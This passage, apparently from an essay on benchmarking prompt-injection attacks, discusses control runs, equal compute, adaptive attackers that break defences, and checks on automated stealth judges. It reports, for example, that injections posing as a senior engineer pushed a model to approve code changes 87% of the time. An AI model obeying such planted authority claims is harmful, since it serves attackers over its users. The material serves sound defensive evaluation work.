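Nemotron had five runs on every task, so its score stays the same, while Opus's lead over it shrinks from 14 points to 5.

SCOOTER, an image benchmark by Fazlija and colleagues, reports attack success and people's ratings of the images separately, so developers can see why an attack did badly. A joint score of 5% could come from an attack that rarely works or from one that people nearly always notice.

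But two separate rates don't determine the joint rate, as the earlier detector example showed. One solution is to publish four counts: attacks that worked and were noticed, worked unnoticed, failed and were noticed, and failed unnoticed. Readers could then calculate either kind of score.

### Controls for a fair comparison

However a test is scored, it needs **a run with no attack**, because the outcome the attacker wants sometimes happens anyway. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) planted injections in long documents and also ran each task on the untouched versions. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed a proposed change to a program, and the attacker wanted it approved. The model approved 13% of changes with no attack, 34% with a plain injected instruction and 87% with an injection that claimed to come from a senior engineer.

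Compared with the control, the plain instruction raised approvals by 21 points and the false claim of authority raised them by 74. The false claim looks 2.6 times as effective when judged by raw approval rates, but 3.5 times as effective when judged by these increases. Leaving out the control inflates the weaker attack's measured success proportionally more, so it could hide a drop in success when an attack is made stealthier.

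Faulty scoring can also produce false successes. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, found that one benchmark's scoring program looked for short answers to planted questions and sometimes found them inside unrelated words. In another benchmark, the only recorded success against Penman's defence came from planted text that happened to be the correct answer. A run with no attack would expose both errors, but not a third, in which the model quoted the injected sentence while reasoning about it and then answered correctly. Someone has to read the recorded successes to find mistakes like that, especially when there are only a few.

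Comparisons also need **equal constraints and equal effort**. A new attack can look better only because its constraints are looser, as TextFooler did. Equal effort is harder to define. Damianakis and Psounis calculated that one attempt by their system took 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, while one attempt by each of three rival systems took 2.9 to 14.5 seconds, including training time. They therefore gave every system the same total computation in their main comparison. One version of their system then beat PIMiner on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, but lost to an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

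Comparing attacks at equal computation suits a developer who tests a model privately and can make as many attempts as the budget allows. A real attacker risks being caught with every failed attempt, so the number of attempts may matter more than the computation each one takes. A benchmark can cover both cases by reporting the success rate after one attempt, ten attempts and so on, along with the computation used.

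The test also needs **an adaptive attacker**. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. Reported attack success rates were originally near zero for most of them, but exceeded 90% for most when attackers adapted to the defences. Penman found a similar gap with a defence that marks untrusted text inside the model. Fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded 0.5% of the time, but an attacker who had the model's parameters and optimised against the defence succeeded in 72% of 50 cases. Further training of the defence reduced this to 14%. That attacker had more access as well as a better search method. On another benchmark, an attacker who only rewrote the injections succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for fixed attacks.

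The Arena can lose this advantage when companies reuse it. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google test their models by replaying a fixed set of attacks from the competition. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also lists the Arena among the outside tests of a new model before release. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the set that Dziemian and colleagues compiled were collected from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, and none of those collected from the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A new model could therefore score well on such a set because most of the attacks suit weaker models, even if new attacks by the same participants would succeed.

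Finally, people need to check the stealth scores, because automatic scores can be badly wrong, as SCOOTER's measures of image quality were. The Arena's judge passed a reply if it scored above 7 out of 10 on every criterion, but the organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

Reflection describes a suitable check, although the judge it tests detects refusals rather than concealment. Three people labelled each of 600 replies. Their agreement on detailed categories was only 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.8 when refusals and helpful changes of subject counted as one category, and the judge's agreement with the majority label was also 0.8. A stealth judge needs the same test, because its scores mean little if people can't agree on whether a reply hides an attack. The test also needs ordinary replies, to reveal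 false alarms.
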